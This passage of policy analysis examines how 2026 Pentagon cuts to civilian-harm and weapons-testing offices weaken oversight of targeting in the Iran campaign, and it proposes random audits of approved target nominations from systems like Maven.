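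In May 2026 the commander of the Iran campaign said US forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm that could have helped. Outside groups can supply some of the missing information, and the Pentagon still confirms some deaths itself. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published in Defense One, reports that the Pentagon's annual report for 2025 confirmed 153 civilian deaths in that year's US air campaign in Yemen.

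Rejected nominations are sometimes easier to resolve because the building is still standing and analysts can keep watching it. Auditors should record how sure they are of each answer and whether it came from a source independent of the original nomination. They should also include unresolved cases in the published total.

### US rules and the offices that would do the auditing

US law requires the Pentagon to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Inspector General lists what the policy must include, such as sharing lessons learned, identifying the causes of casualties, giving the public a way to submit allegations, and dealing regularly with outside organisations. A 2016 executive order also called for reviews or investigations of incidents involving civilian casualties. These rules start from harm that somebody reports. The Inspector General's list does not include a record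 of what a reviewer opened before approving a nomination, or random checks of approvals that nobody has complained about.

The law also requires a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects data. The center still exists, but The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept, reports that its staff fell from 40 to nine and that those who remain say they are not allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab. The committee that oversaw the 2022 plan did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025. Central Command's own team shrank to one person, from 16 according to Defense One or ten according to Bloomberg.

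Commanders had opposed these cuts. In a poll that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in early 2025, none of them chose to eliminate the programme. Central Command warned that cutting it would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The warning is informed professional judgement, but it included no measured error rate. Bloomberg could not establish that a review by the missing staff would have raised doubts about the Minab school.

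At a House hearing in May 2026, the Army Secretary attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The Pentagon's policy chief had already rejected the Inspector General's recommendation for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, so the recommendation remained open.

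The Pentagon office that tests new weapons and software has also shrunk. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, although the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026. The testing office would be well placed to measure how often a system like Maven produces false nominations, which auditors need to know before they can judge the people who review them.

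Some of this capacity may return. In April 2026 the policy chief proposed restoring the civilian-harm programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size, and Defense One reports that the commanders endorsed the idea. He wrote in his memo that the programme would cover investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Auditing 100 randomly chosen approvals a week, at one hour each, would occupy two or three full-time staff, but the purposes he listed don't include such audits.
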